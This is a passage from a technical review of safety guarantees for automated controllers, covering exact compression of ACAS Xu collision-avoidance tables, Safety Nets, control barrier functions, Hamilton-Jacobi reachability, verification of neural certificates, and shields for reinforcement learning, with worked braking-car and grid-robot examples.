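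Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety, and succeeded for speeds of the aircraft itself between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies only to the rounded system, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to round the inputs in flight too. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they again found a collision using the original networks. The proof is also of little practical use because nearly all of its speed range lies above the maximum ground speed in the ACAS X standards, which Christensen and colleagues give as 600 knots (about 1,013 ft/s).

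Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, so a single batch would most likely contain no collisions. In 150 million runs with converging altitudes, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 343 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

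The search doesn't measure how often such encounters occur in real traffic. Simulations of realistic encounters are better for estimating that. Bak and Tran also ran the search only on the networks, so it's unclear how many of these collisions the original table would have avoided.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues avoid the networks' errors by compressing the ACAS Xu table without changing any of its advice. They use binary decision diagrams, which answer a question about a state by testing one bit at a time and following a branch after each test. Where two branches would continue in the same way, the diagram stores the shared part only once. Ferrara and colleagues proved that some systems have no compact diagram, but in ACAS Xu large groups of neighbouring states share the same advice.

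ACAS Xu has five tables for turns, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each. For each table, Boniol and colleagues built diagrams that test whether a given state produces a particular advisory. Four diagrams are enough for the five advisories, because a state that matches none of the four must produce the fifth. They wrote each state as 30 bits, using a code in which neighbouring values differ by one bit, so that similar states share more of the diagram. The order in which a diagram tests the bits also affects its size. For one table, letting the software change that order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

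The result matched the table in every state. Boniol and colleagues compared its size and speed with those of the table and the networks on a desktop computer, using ten million random states:

| Representation | Storage per table | Average lookup | Slowest lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 8.0 ms |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3.0 ms |
| Decision diagrams | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2.6 ms |

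The table was the slowest, although Julian and colleagues had found table lookups about 100 times faster than their network, so speed evidently depends heavily on the hardware and the program. Lookup times for the table ranged from about a microsecond to 8 milliseconds, so a lookup in a very large table may not take constant time. All of these times are short compared with the one second between decisions. On four small embedded computers, which could not hold the original table, the diagrams averaged 3 to 7 microseconds and the networks 72 to 514. On a programmable chip, no diagram lookup took longer than 2.2 microseconds.

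Much of the size reduction comes from storing only the best advisory and discarding the scores. A plain list of advisories, at half a byte per state, would take about 45 MB per table, so the diagrams are roughly 16 to 25 times smaller. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that without scores their version can't handle several intruders. Without scores, it also can't average over uncertain states or apply penalties in flight. They estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

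Exact compression also preserves any faults in the table. Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to check ten properties that an earlier project had verified on some of the networks. A program checks each property by combining the diagram with a second one that describes violations, then looking for a state that satisfies both. Four of the ten properties failed in at least one of the five tables. An exact match to the tables cannot show whether they give bad advice in some states or the properties were the wrong requirements.

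### Safety Nets

Another way to remove the networks' errors is to keep the networks and store a list of exceptions. In this design, called a *Safety Net*, a program first checks whether the current state is on the list. If so, it uses the stored advice from the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced the design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the states into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, they used verification tools to try to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table's throughout the box, including between entries. If they couldn't prove this, they added the box to the list. The study covered 304,000 boxes, all with fixed speeds and both aircraft at the same altitude.

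Christensen and colleagues apply the idea to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS but replace the proofs with a simpler check. They run the networks on every state in the table and store each state where a network's advice differs from the table's. This gives no guarantee for states between the table's entries, so in flight the system has to round each state to the nearest entry.

Their networks gave the right advice in 99.65% of states for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. With the exceptions included, HorizontalCAS takes up 4.76 MiB and VerticalCAS 222.83 MiB, more than 99% of which is exceptions. Training took 77 hours for HorizontalCAS and 269 hours for VerticalCAS. On a desktop processor, a decision takes 20 microseconds for HorizontalCAS and 46 for VerticalCAS. Decisions take somewhat longer on a graphics card.

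Christensen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS, but they compare both with a 4 GiB table for the real ACAS X. The tables they compressed are about 41 MB and 1.22 GB, so the reductions are roughly ninefold and fivefold. Even these figures overstate the compression, because the networks were trained only to pick the best advisory and don't reproduce the tables' scores. A plain list of advisories, at half a byte per state, would take about 1 MB for HorizontalCAS and 18 MB for VerticalCAS. Each list would give the same advice as the original table in every state and be smaller than the corresponding Safety Net. Storing the Safety Nets more compactly would help, but Christensen and colleagues estimate that the one for VerticalCAS would still take about 20 MiB.

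The result of the comparison might be different for the real systems, whose tables are much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions in the standards would take about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each part of HorizontalCAS. They expect a full-scale Safety Net to be considerably larger than theirs, but they haven't built one.

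A Safety Net guarantees agreement with the table, which is weaker than a guarantee against collisions. But Christensen and colleagues' version already rounds its inputs, so it has a finite number of possible decisions, and engineers could in principle test it with a backward search like Bak and Tran's.

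## Barrier certificates and reachable sets

Bak and Tran traced more than a million sets of collision states backwards in time to find out whether ACAS Xu's networks could cause a collision. A *barrier certificate* can sometimes prove a system safe without tracing any trajectories. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and the system is safe if the function satisfies three inequalities. Engineers find the function and check the inequalities offline. At runtime, a guard only has to evaluate the function and its gradient, which is its slope in each direction.

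### Three conditions that imply safety

Suppose a system's state x changes at a rate ẋ = f(x), where f covers both the physics and one particular controller. Let h be a smooth function of the state, and let ḣ be the rate at which h changes as the system moves, which is the dot product of h's gradient with f(x). The function h is a barrier certificate if

- h(x) ≥ 0 in every state where the system may start,
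- h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state, and
- ḣ(x) > 0 in every state where h(x) = 0.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives the same conditions with the signs reversed.

To prove this, suppose a trajectory begins in an allowed starting state and reaches an unsafe one. Then h begins at zero or above and ends below zero. Since h changes continuously, there is a last moment when it equals zero, after which it is negative. So h can't be rising at that moment, which contradicts the third condition.

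For the braking car, the natural candidate is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Under full braking, every metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre, so h stays constant. The car is safe, but the third condition narrowly fails because ḣ is zero at the boundary. Engineers can fix this by assuming slightly weaker brakes than the car has. If the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and the certificate assumes 7, then ḣ = v/7, which is positive while the car is moving.

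This certificate covers only a car that is already braking. Changing the controller changes f, so engineers have to check the third condition again. That is a serious drawback if the controller is a neural network that developers retrain every few weeks.

### A condition that any controller can meet

A control barrier function avoids this by leaving the input u open. Many vehicles and robots have dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the input has a linear effect on the motion. For such a system, h is a control barrier function if no unsafe state has h ≥ 0 and if, in every state where h ≥ 0, at least one available input satisfies

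ḣ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, measured per second. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.)

If every input the system receives satisfies this inequality, the quantity h·e^(αt) never decreases, because its rate of change is (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt). Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so if h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. This argument does not depend on where the inputs come from, so any primary controller can be used.

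The guard, usually called a *safety filter*, looks for the input closest to the proposed one that satisfies the inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh and the limits on u

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints. It has only as many unknowns as the system has inputs, such as steering and torque for a car. If the proposed input already satisfies the constraints, the filter returns it unchanged. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists three requirements for the guarantee: h must satisfy the definition under the real input limits, the program must always have a solution, and the set where h ≥ 0 must contain no failures.

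The requirement about input limits is easy to overlook. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) defines a control barrier function without limits on the input. Under that definition, d − v²/24 would qualify for the braking car, although it is based on braking at 12 m/s². A filter using it could command braking at 12 m/s² when the car can brake at only 8 m/s².

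Plain distance, h = d, fails for another reason. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the filter can't immediately change that rate by adjusting the acceleration. For such cases, Derajić points to more elaborate constructions that use higher derivatives of h. For the car, including the stopping distance in h also brings in the acceleration, because the rate of change of h then depends on it.

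### The filter on the braking car

With h = d − v²/(2b), the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and b is 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 metres, so h is 15. With α = 1 per second, u can be at most 8 × (15/20 − 1) = −2, so the car must brake at 2 m/s² or more. With α = 2, the limit is 8 × (30/20 − 1) = 4, so the car may accelerate at up to 4 m/s².

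The constant α therefore controls how quickly the car may use up its margin, but doesn't change which states count as safe. With α = 1, a margin of 15 metres must still be at least 5.5 metres after one second, and with α = 2, at least 2.0 metres. The table shows the effect for a car at 20 m/s.

| α (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 40 m | Distance at which the car can no longer hold its speed |
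|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 m/s² | 65 m |
| 1 | −2 m/s² | 45 m |
| 2 | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 10 | 52 m/s² (no real limit) | 27 m |

A small α makes the filter act early and gently, which is more comfortable but more conservative. If α is large, the filter doesn't override the primary controller until the car is close to the boundary, and then it has to brake hard. The simple guard described earlier, which only checks whether the next state is still safe, let the car hold 20 m/s at 27.5 metres. A filter with α = 1 would require braking at 7 m/s² at that distance.

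For any α, the limit on u never falls below −b while h ≥ 0, so full braking always satisfies it. This makes h a valid control barrier function for the car. For a learned or hand-designed h, the program may sometimes have no solution, and the filter would then return nothing. Designers often prevent this by letting the filter violate the inequality. They relax the condition to ḣ ≥ −αh − ς, where ς is a *slack* variable, and add a penalty ρς² to the quantity that the filter minimises.

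Derajić notes that with this kind of penalty, the filter usually violates the condition slightly even when it could have satisfied it. In the car example with α = 1, if the primary controller proposes holding speed, the strict filter brakes at 2 m/s². A filter that minimises ½(u − u_proposed)² + ρς² brakes at 1.85 m/s² with ρ = 1 and 1.98 m/s² with ρ = 10. The safety proof applies only while the slack is zero, so such a design relies on a large penalty and some spare margin.

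### Computing the largest safe set

The braking car is simple enough that h has a formula. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a general method for computing such a function when there is no formula. It starts from a function c(x) that measures how far state x currently is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative if x has already failed. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest value c will take, starting from x, if the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances act as badly as possible. The safe set is every state where V(x) ≥ 0.

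For the car, c is the distance d, and the best action is full braking. The closest the car will then come to the obstacle is d − v²/(2b), so the h used above is also the value function. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, V is 15 metres, which is how far from the obstacle the car will stop if it brakes fully.

A computer usually calculates V on a grid of states, working backwards in time:

1. Set V equal to c at every grid point.
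2. At each point, estimate the gradient of V from neighbouring points. Find the input that makes V rise fastest (or fall slowest) against the worst disturbance, and add the resulting change over a short time step to V.
3. Wherever the new value is greater than c, replace it with c, because the lowest future value can't be higher than the present one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

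For the car at 40 metres and 20 m/s, V starts at 40. It falls to 24 once the steps cover one second, because a braking car travels 16 metres in that time. It falls to 16 at two seconds and 15 at 2.5 seconds, then stays there because the car has stopped.

A *least-restrictive filter* uses the same stored function, V, for both its runtime check and its fallback. It passes every proposed input while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the filter uses V's gradient to find the input that maximizes V's rate of change, and switches to it. For the car, this rate is −v − vu/b, which is highest when u = −b, so the filter brakes fully.

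Engineers can also use V as the h in a quadratic program, which then intervenes earlier and more smoothly. Derajić explains that this works because wherever V ≥ 0 and has a gradient, some input keeps V from falling, and that input satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh for every α. The resulting safe set is the largest that the physics allows. But V may have kinks where it has no gradient, so strictly speaking it is only a candidate control barrier function.

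The main obstacle is the size of the grid. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, Borquez (2026) computed V for a small robot with three state variables (two for position, one for heading). The grid had 101 × 281 × 181 points (about 5.1 million), which takes 20 MB at four bytes per value. With three more variables at 100 values each, it would need about 20 TB. According to Derajić, grid methods are practical up to roughly five or six variables, and even small problems take seconds to minutes.

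Each solution is also valid for only one arrangement of obstacles. A robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would need a new solution after every observation, and computing one may take too long even with a warm start from the old solution. If all obstacles have the same shape and move in the same way, engineers can avoid this by describing each obstacle's position relative to the robot. A single offline solution for one robot and one obstacle then applies to every obstacle, and the robot combines the results at runtime. The combined function is again only a candidate, because an action that avoids one obstacle may lead towards another.

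### Learning the value function

A neural network can replace the grid, much as networks replaced the tables in ACAS Xu. One approach computes V on a grid for many small problems and trains a network to reproduce the results. Another, DeepReach, trains the network without a grid to satisfy the equation that the backward steps solve at randomly chosen states.

This makes much larger systems possible. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, and also includes a small racing car whose network takes more than 16,000 input values. Derajić trained candidates for systems with up to 13 states, using examples from a search over the most extreme inputs, such as full throttle and full braking.

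None of these networks comes with a proof. *ConDR* (2026) notes that a learned value function is exact only in the limit where it satisfies the equation everywhere, and training checks only a sample of states. An error near the boundary can flip the sign of V and make an unsafe state look safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) describes a further problem. If a network satisfies the equation everywhere except at kinks, its errors there are optimistic. Kinks can occur where the best response changes abruptly, for instance from passing an obstacle on the left to passing on the right. Both papers therefore train networks towards a *subsolution*, a function meant to stay at or below the true V, so that errors lead to needless interventions instead of collisions.

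Derajić designs the filter so that it can't classify a point inside a detected obstacle as safe, however badly the network performs. Since V is never greater than c, it can be written as c minus a correction that is zero or positive. The network learns only the correction, and the robot calculates c directly from its sensors. The network can still underestimate the correction, which for the braking car is the stopping distance, so the filter can classify a state as safe when a collision is already unavoidable.

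Dallas and colleagues show how large the errors can be. They trained value functions for a racing car with eight state variables, including its sideslip, wheel angle and torque. Randomly chosen training states rarely fall near the boundary of the safe set, so they took extra training states from calculated trajectories that barely stay safe. For a network with two hidden layers and 30,000 rounds of training, this reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30. Longer training reduced it to about 0.08. With 50,000 rounds, the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set was 0.73 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.46 when the boundary states were chosen uniformly. The reference set came from a larger learned network, because nobody can compute the exact set for this system.

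On a real car, the filter took about 3 milliseconds per decision. It reduced the driver's speed from 13.5 to 9.7 m/s before the turns and kept the car on the track. These results are encouraging, but the filter failed in 8% of simulated cases, so it is not sound.

### Verifying a learned certificate

To turn a learned function into a certificate, engineers have to prove that its inequalities hold for every state in a continuous region, not only the states they test.

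If h and the dynamics are polynomials, a *sum-of-squares* program can search for a way to write the relevant expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. An *SMT solver*, a general-purpose logic program, can instead search for a state that violates the conditions, and it proves that they hold if no such state exists. *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) reports times for both. On one problem, an SMT solver took 247 seconds and a sum-of-squares program took 11 seconds. For a flexible robot arm, the SMT solver verified a very small neural barrier function in 5.4 seconds, and the sum-of-squares program took 9.5 seconds for a polynomial one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that such methods usually scale poorly, partly because they make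 little use of graphics processors.

Li and colleagues recommend *bound propagation*, in which a program calculates linear functions that are guaranteed to lie above and below a network's outputs over a region, rather than the exact outputs. If the lower bound is positive throughout the region, the network's output must be positive there. If not, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, since the bounds get tighter as regions get smaller.

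For example, suppose a program has to prove that F(x) = 0.2 + max(0, x) − 0.5x is positive for all x between −1 and 1. The term max(0, x) is a ReLU, the most common nonlinear part of a neural network. It is never less than 0, so F(x) is at least 0.2 − 0.5x. This bound falls to −0.3 at x = 1, so it doesn't prove that F(x) is positive. The program then splits the range at zero. In the left half, max(0, x) is 0, so F(x) = 0.2 − 0.5x, which is at least 0.2. In the right half, max(0, x) is x, so F(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, which is also at least 0.2, and this completes the proof. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions like these at once.

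Barrier functions need an extra step because ḣ depends on the network's gradient as well as its output. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended bound propagation to gradients and tested it on systems with two to four state variables. On an old desktop computer, the method verified one network in 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 for an SMT solver, and a second in 5.83 seconds, compared with 1,820. On two others, the SMT solver ran out of time, while bound propagation took 25 and 145 seconds. The hardest case took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions, so the computation required can still rise steeply.

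### Training until the proof succeeds

A freshly trained network usually fails verification, so engineers alternate between training and checking. When the verifier finds a state that violates the conditions, called a *counterexample*, they train the network on it, and they repeat this until the verifier finds no more. The training doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the final check establishes the proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls combining an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works on many kinds of problems.

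The process can be slow if each round corrects only one isolated violation. A common shortcut is to look for violations with a quick local search and run the verifier only when the search finds nothing. But the search may have missed some, and then a long verification run is wasted. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, instead try to map all the violations at once. They test random states, use decision trees to divide the state space into boxes, and pick out the boxes where violations are common. They then train the network on many examples from each of these boxes. The map is approximate, so an exact verifier still has to check the finished network.

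Their certificate covers a single fixed backup controller. The verifier proves that every state in the certified region is safe, and that one step of the backup controller from any state in the region ends in the region. This is a barrier certificate for a system that moves in discrete steps. It can also be used to guard any other controller. Like the simple guard for the braking car, the filter passes an action only if the predicted next state is in the certified region. Because the prediction covers a whole step, the filter doesn't need α or a quadratic program.

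Clement and colleagues compared their method with a local-search method on five systems, with a 150-minute limit. The table gives averages over three runs. The share certified is the proportion of states in the certified region, out of all those from which the backup controller avoids failure for 100 steps.

| System | State variables | Share certified | Total time | Total time with local search |
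|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 108 s | 219 s |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 95% | 1,287 s | 5,793 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | 62% | 1,729 s | over the limit |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 45% | 1,970 s | 8,326 s |
| Three-jointed robot arm | 6 | 70% | 1,732 s | 7,955 s |

Training takes most of the total time. Average verification time ranged from 3 seconds for the pendulum to 70 seconds for the arm. Total time depends on more than the number of variables. The arm has six, but its dynamics are linear, and it took less total time than the pole on the cart.

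The share of states certified may matter more in practice than the training time. For the pole on the cart, the certificate leaves out more than half of the states from which the backup controller would have succeeded, so a guard based on it would be very conservative. Clement and colleagues think the cause is their use of rectangular boxes, which fit curved boundaries badly.

Their networks are also very small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. For a system with four state variables, evaluating one takes about 1,200 multiplications, which is negligible at runtime. These proofs cover at most six state variables, compared with 80 for the learned value functions that have no proof.

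Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification in one procedure. Their training loss uses guaranteed bounds on the network's output to measure the worst error that could occur anywhere in a set of states, whereas an ordinary loss measures errors at individual states. The loss for the unsafe states, for example, is zero only if the bounds show that the output has the correct sign at all of them. For the third condition, the program finds small sets that together cover the whole boundary, then bounds ḣ on each. A total loss of zero is a proof, so no separate verifier is needed. However, because the bounds are conservative, the loss may stay above zero even for a valid certificate.

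### What the proofs assume about the dynamics

All these proofs are about equations that describe the system, so they apply to the real system only as far as the equations match it. In Clement and colleagues' work, the verifier checks a neural network trained to imitate how the system moves under the backup controller, rather than the original equations. Their safety theorem assumes that this network is exactly right throughout the certified region. They suggest adding a margin for its errors but haven't done so. For the model racing car, the equations also assume small steering errors and a corridor of constant width.

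They tested that certificate in a more realistic simulation with obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The car collided in all five runs without the guard and in none of the five with it. But five runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The backup controller on its own collided in four of the five runs, so the conditions of the theorem evidently didn't always hold. The guard also braked whenever the car left the certified region. The theorem doesn't cover this braking, which may well have prevented some of the collisions.

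Engineers can allow for inexact equations by proving safety against every disturbance up to some limit. Suppose a slope or a tailwind can add up to 1 m/s² to the braking car's acceleration. In the worst case, brakes of 8 m/s² slow the car at only 7 m/s², so the barrier function becomes h = d − v²/14. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, h is 11.4 instead of 15, and with α = 1 the car must brake at 4 m/s² instead of 2. Choosing the disturbance limit involves the same trade-off as choosing the front car's assumed braking limit in the safe-gap formula. Someone still has to notice if a steeper hill exceeds the disturbance limit.

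Many of the proofs also assume that the controller can react at every instant, but real controllers update at intervals. Suppose α is 20 and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 26 metres to go, so h is 1. The filter allows the car to hold its speed, because αh/v is 1. By the next check, a tenth of a second later, the car has travelled 2 metres and h is −1. It can no longer stop in time, although it satisfied the inequality at the previous check.

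Borquez measured this effect on a simulated robot moving at 0.3 m/s among four obstacles. The simulation used an exact model and perfect sensing, and the primary controller deliberately ignored the obstacles. With a least-restrictive filter that updated every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs avoided a collision. The theory guarantees safety when the filter updates continuously.

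Borquez addresses this by making the filter act one interval earlier. A second offline computation finds every state from which the system could enter the unsafe region before the next update if the primary controller applied the worst possible inputs. For the braking car at 20 m/s, with checks every 0.1 seconds and a top acceleration of 3 m/s², V can fall by about 2.8 metres between checks, so the filter would take over when V reaches 2.8 instead of 0.

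This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to the original value function, which still assumes that the evasive action can change continuously once it has begun. This may not fully explain them, because the shortest interval had the most failures. Borquez suggests that longer intervals did better because they have a larger safety margin. Errors in the grid may also have contributed, since the robot typically entered the obstacle region by 6 to 16 millimetres in the failed runs, less than the 20 millimetres between grid points.

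## Shields that list the allowed actions

Control barrier functions suit systems with inputs that vary smoothly, such as braking force. Many systems instead choose among a few separate actions, such as turning into one corridor or another. For these, engineers can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state and store them in a *shield*, a map from each state to its allowed actions. The ACAS X tables also cover every combination of state and action, but ACAS X uses them to select one manoeuvre, whereas a shield lets the primary controller take any allowed action.

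### Solving a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed shields for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its *policy*. Without a shield, the program may have to cause an accident to learn that an action is dangerous.

Engineers supply the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The model has a finite number of states and can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do. The rules can involve time. For example, if a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened, the state also has to include how long it has been open.

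A program then treats the model as a game in which the system and the environment take turns. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The *winning region* contains every state from which the system can win whatever the environment does, so it is the safe set of this model. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. It can give the policy a list of these actions, or let the policy choose freely and replace only unsafe choices.

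### A three-by-three grid

Suppose a robot moves around nine squares:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | dry | ice | dry |
| **Centre** | dry | ice | dry |
| **Bottom** | dry | pit | dry |

At each step it heads north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if it meets the outer wall. On a dry square it always moves as commanded. On ice it may instead slide one square south. A program finds the winning region by deleting squares:

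1. It starts with the eight squares that are not the pit.
2. From the lower ice, the robot may slide into the pit whichever way it heads, so the program deletes that square.
3. From the upper ice, the robot may slide onto the lower ice whichever way it heads, so the program deletes that square too.
4. From each dry square, at least one action keeps the robot on dry ground. There is nothing left to delete, so the program stops.

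If the robot slides twice from the upper ice, it falls into the pit no matter which moves it chooses. This danger is easy to miss because no single move from the upper ice can end in the pit.

The finished shield allows north, south and west in the western column, and north, south and east in the eastern column. It allows 18 of the 32 combinations of action and non-pit square. Checking an action takes one lookup. The shield is sound, but it never lets the robot cross from west to east.

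### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield like this one treats a slide as equally bad whether it happens half the time or once in a million moves. A probabilistic shield uses the actual probabilities. For each state and action, a program calculates the probability of later failure if the robot makes the safest choices from then on.

Suppose the robot slides on 10% of its moves on ice. From the lower ice, heading east or west is safest and carries a 10% risk of falling into the pit. From the upper ice, the same choice leads to the pit only if the robot slides twice, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A shield with a 5% risk threshold therefore lets the robot step onto the upper ice but not the lower.

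If the robot then slides onto the lower ice, every action carries a risk of at least 10%, so none meets the threshold. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles such cases by allowing only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem with a relative threshold. Its shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes, and operators can change δ at runtime without redoing the analysis. But on a dry square the lowest risk is zero, so the shield allows only zero-risk actions and never lets the robot cross either.

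Limiting the risk of each decision also doesn't limit the total risk. If the robot crosses the upper ice 100 times with a 1% risk each time, it has a 63% chance of ending up in the pit.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit and leave alone every policy that already respects that limit. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms has a risk of 50%, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. When the robot heads for the fatal exit in one room, the shield can't tell from the robot's history what it would have done in the other. The shield must therefore either allow the fatal exit in both rooms,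 which permits certain failure, or block it in at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

The program chooses which risks to allow. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the policy's past decisions. It adds each decision to the shield, together with the history that led to it, if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little room for a useful one later.

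Heck and colleagues tested this on a model of a delivery drone with 1,859 states and a 20% limit on the probability of a crash. Without a shield, the policy crashed with probability 24%. A shield with a threshold on each decision blocked nothing, so the risk stayed at 24%. An absolute shield prevented every crash but allowed only 21% of the policy's choices. The new shield allowed 66% and kept the risk at 20%. Because it depends on history, it needed 229 MB of memory and processed 1,600 queries per second, compared with 1.7 MB and 2,700 queries per second for the absolute shield.

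These guarantees also depend on the probabilities in the model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from recorded data and assume the worst values within a margin of error. For N observations of an action, the margin is

√(ln(2/ε) / (2N))

where ε is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. Suppose the robot slid in 10% of 1,000 recorded attempts to head east from each ice square, and ε is 0.001. The margin is 6.2 percentage points, so the shield assumes that the robot slides 16.2% of the time. The risk on the upper ice is then 2.6%, still below the 5% threshold. With only 100 attempts, the assumed figure is 29.5%, the risk is 8.7%, and the shield blocks the crossing. More data therefore makes the shield less conservative.

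### Why shields grow so quickly

If a state has n variables with k possible values each, there are kⁿ states, and the offline phase has to analyse every action in each of them. Suppose a robot shares a floor of 100 squares with four other vehicles. There are 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations of positions. With four actions and one bit per action in each state, the shield takes 5 GB. A program that handles a million states per second needs almost three hours for one pass over all the states, and solving the game usually takes many passes. A fifth vehicle raises the size to 500 GB and the time per pass to more than 11 days.

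Leaving out variables that don't affect safety can make a shield's model much smaller. Jansen and colleagues built shields for Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats dots while avoiding ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because each dot may be present or eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the character, and a model without them has about 10¹² states.

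That was still too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead. This let them ignore distant ghosts and analyse small parts of the model separately. They also calculated the risk from each ghost on its own and combined the results. The offline phase took about 10 minutes for a small maze with one ghost and 5.5 hours for a large one with four.

During training, the shield raised the share of games won in the small maze from 4% to 84%. In the large maze, the program won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved. The shorter horizon of ten steps saved computation but missed slower dangers, such as the character being surrounded.

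### Choosing better coordinates

When variables such as position and speed are continuous, engineers usually divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state. The shield allows an action in a cell only if the action can lead only to safe cells from every point in that cell. With large cells, this test rejects many safe actions. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse rectangular grid, every cell contains some point from which the object might reach an unsafe cell, so the program removes cells from the safe set until none are left.

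Smaller cells can solve this, but the grid then needs many more of them. Brorholt and colleagues instead use the object's angle and its distance from the centre as the grid's coordinates. The distance never changes, so the object stays in the same row of cells and the program doesn't need to delete any more of them.

For a bouncing ball that a player can hit, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air, and kept velocity, whose sign shows whether the ball is rising or falling. Pairing energy with height made every cell unsafe, because those two values don't show the ball's direction. For a pole balanced on a cart, they knew of no suitable constant quantity, so they ran a rough analysis three steps ahead, fitted a curve through the middle of the safe region, and measured the pole's angular speed relative to that curve.

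They then converted each shield into a *decision tree*, a series of questions such as "is the speed below 3?" that leads to a set of allowed actions. One branch can cover many neighbouring cells that allow the same actions.

| System | Coordinates | Cells | Tree nodes | Time to build shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | original | 176,400 | 4,913 | 161 s |
| | transformed | 27,300 | 544 | 10 s |
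| Bouncing ball | original | 520,000 | 940 | 19 min |
| | transformed | 650 | 49 | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | original | 900 | 99 | under 1 s |
| | transformed | 400 | 32 | under 1 s |

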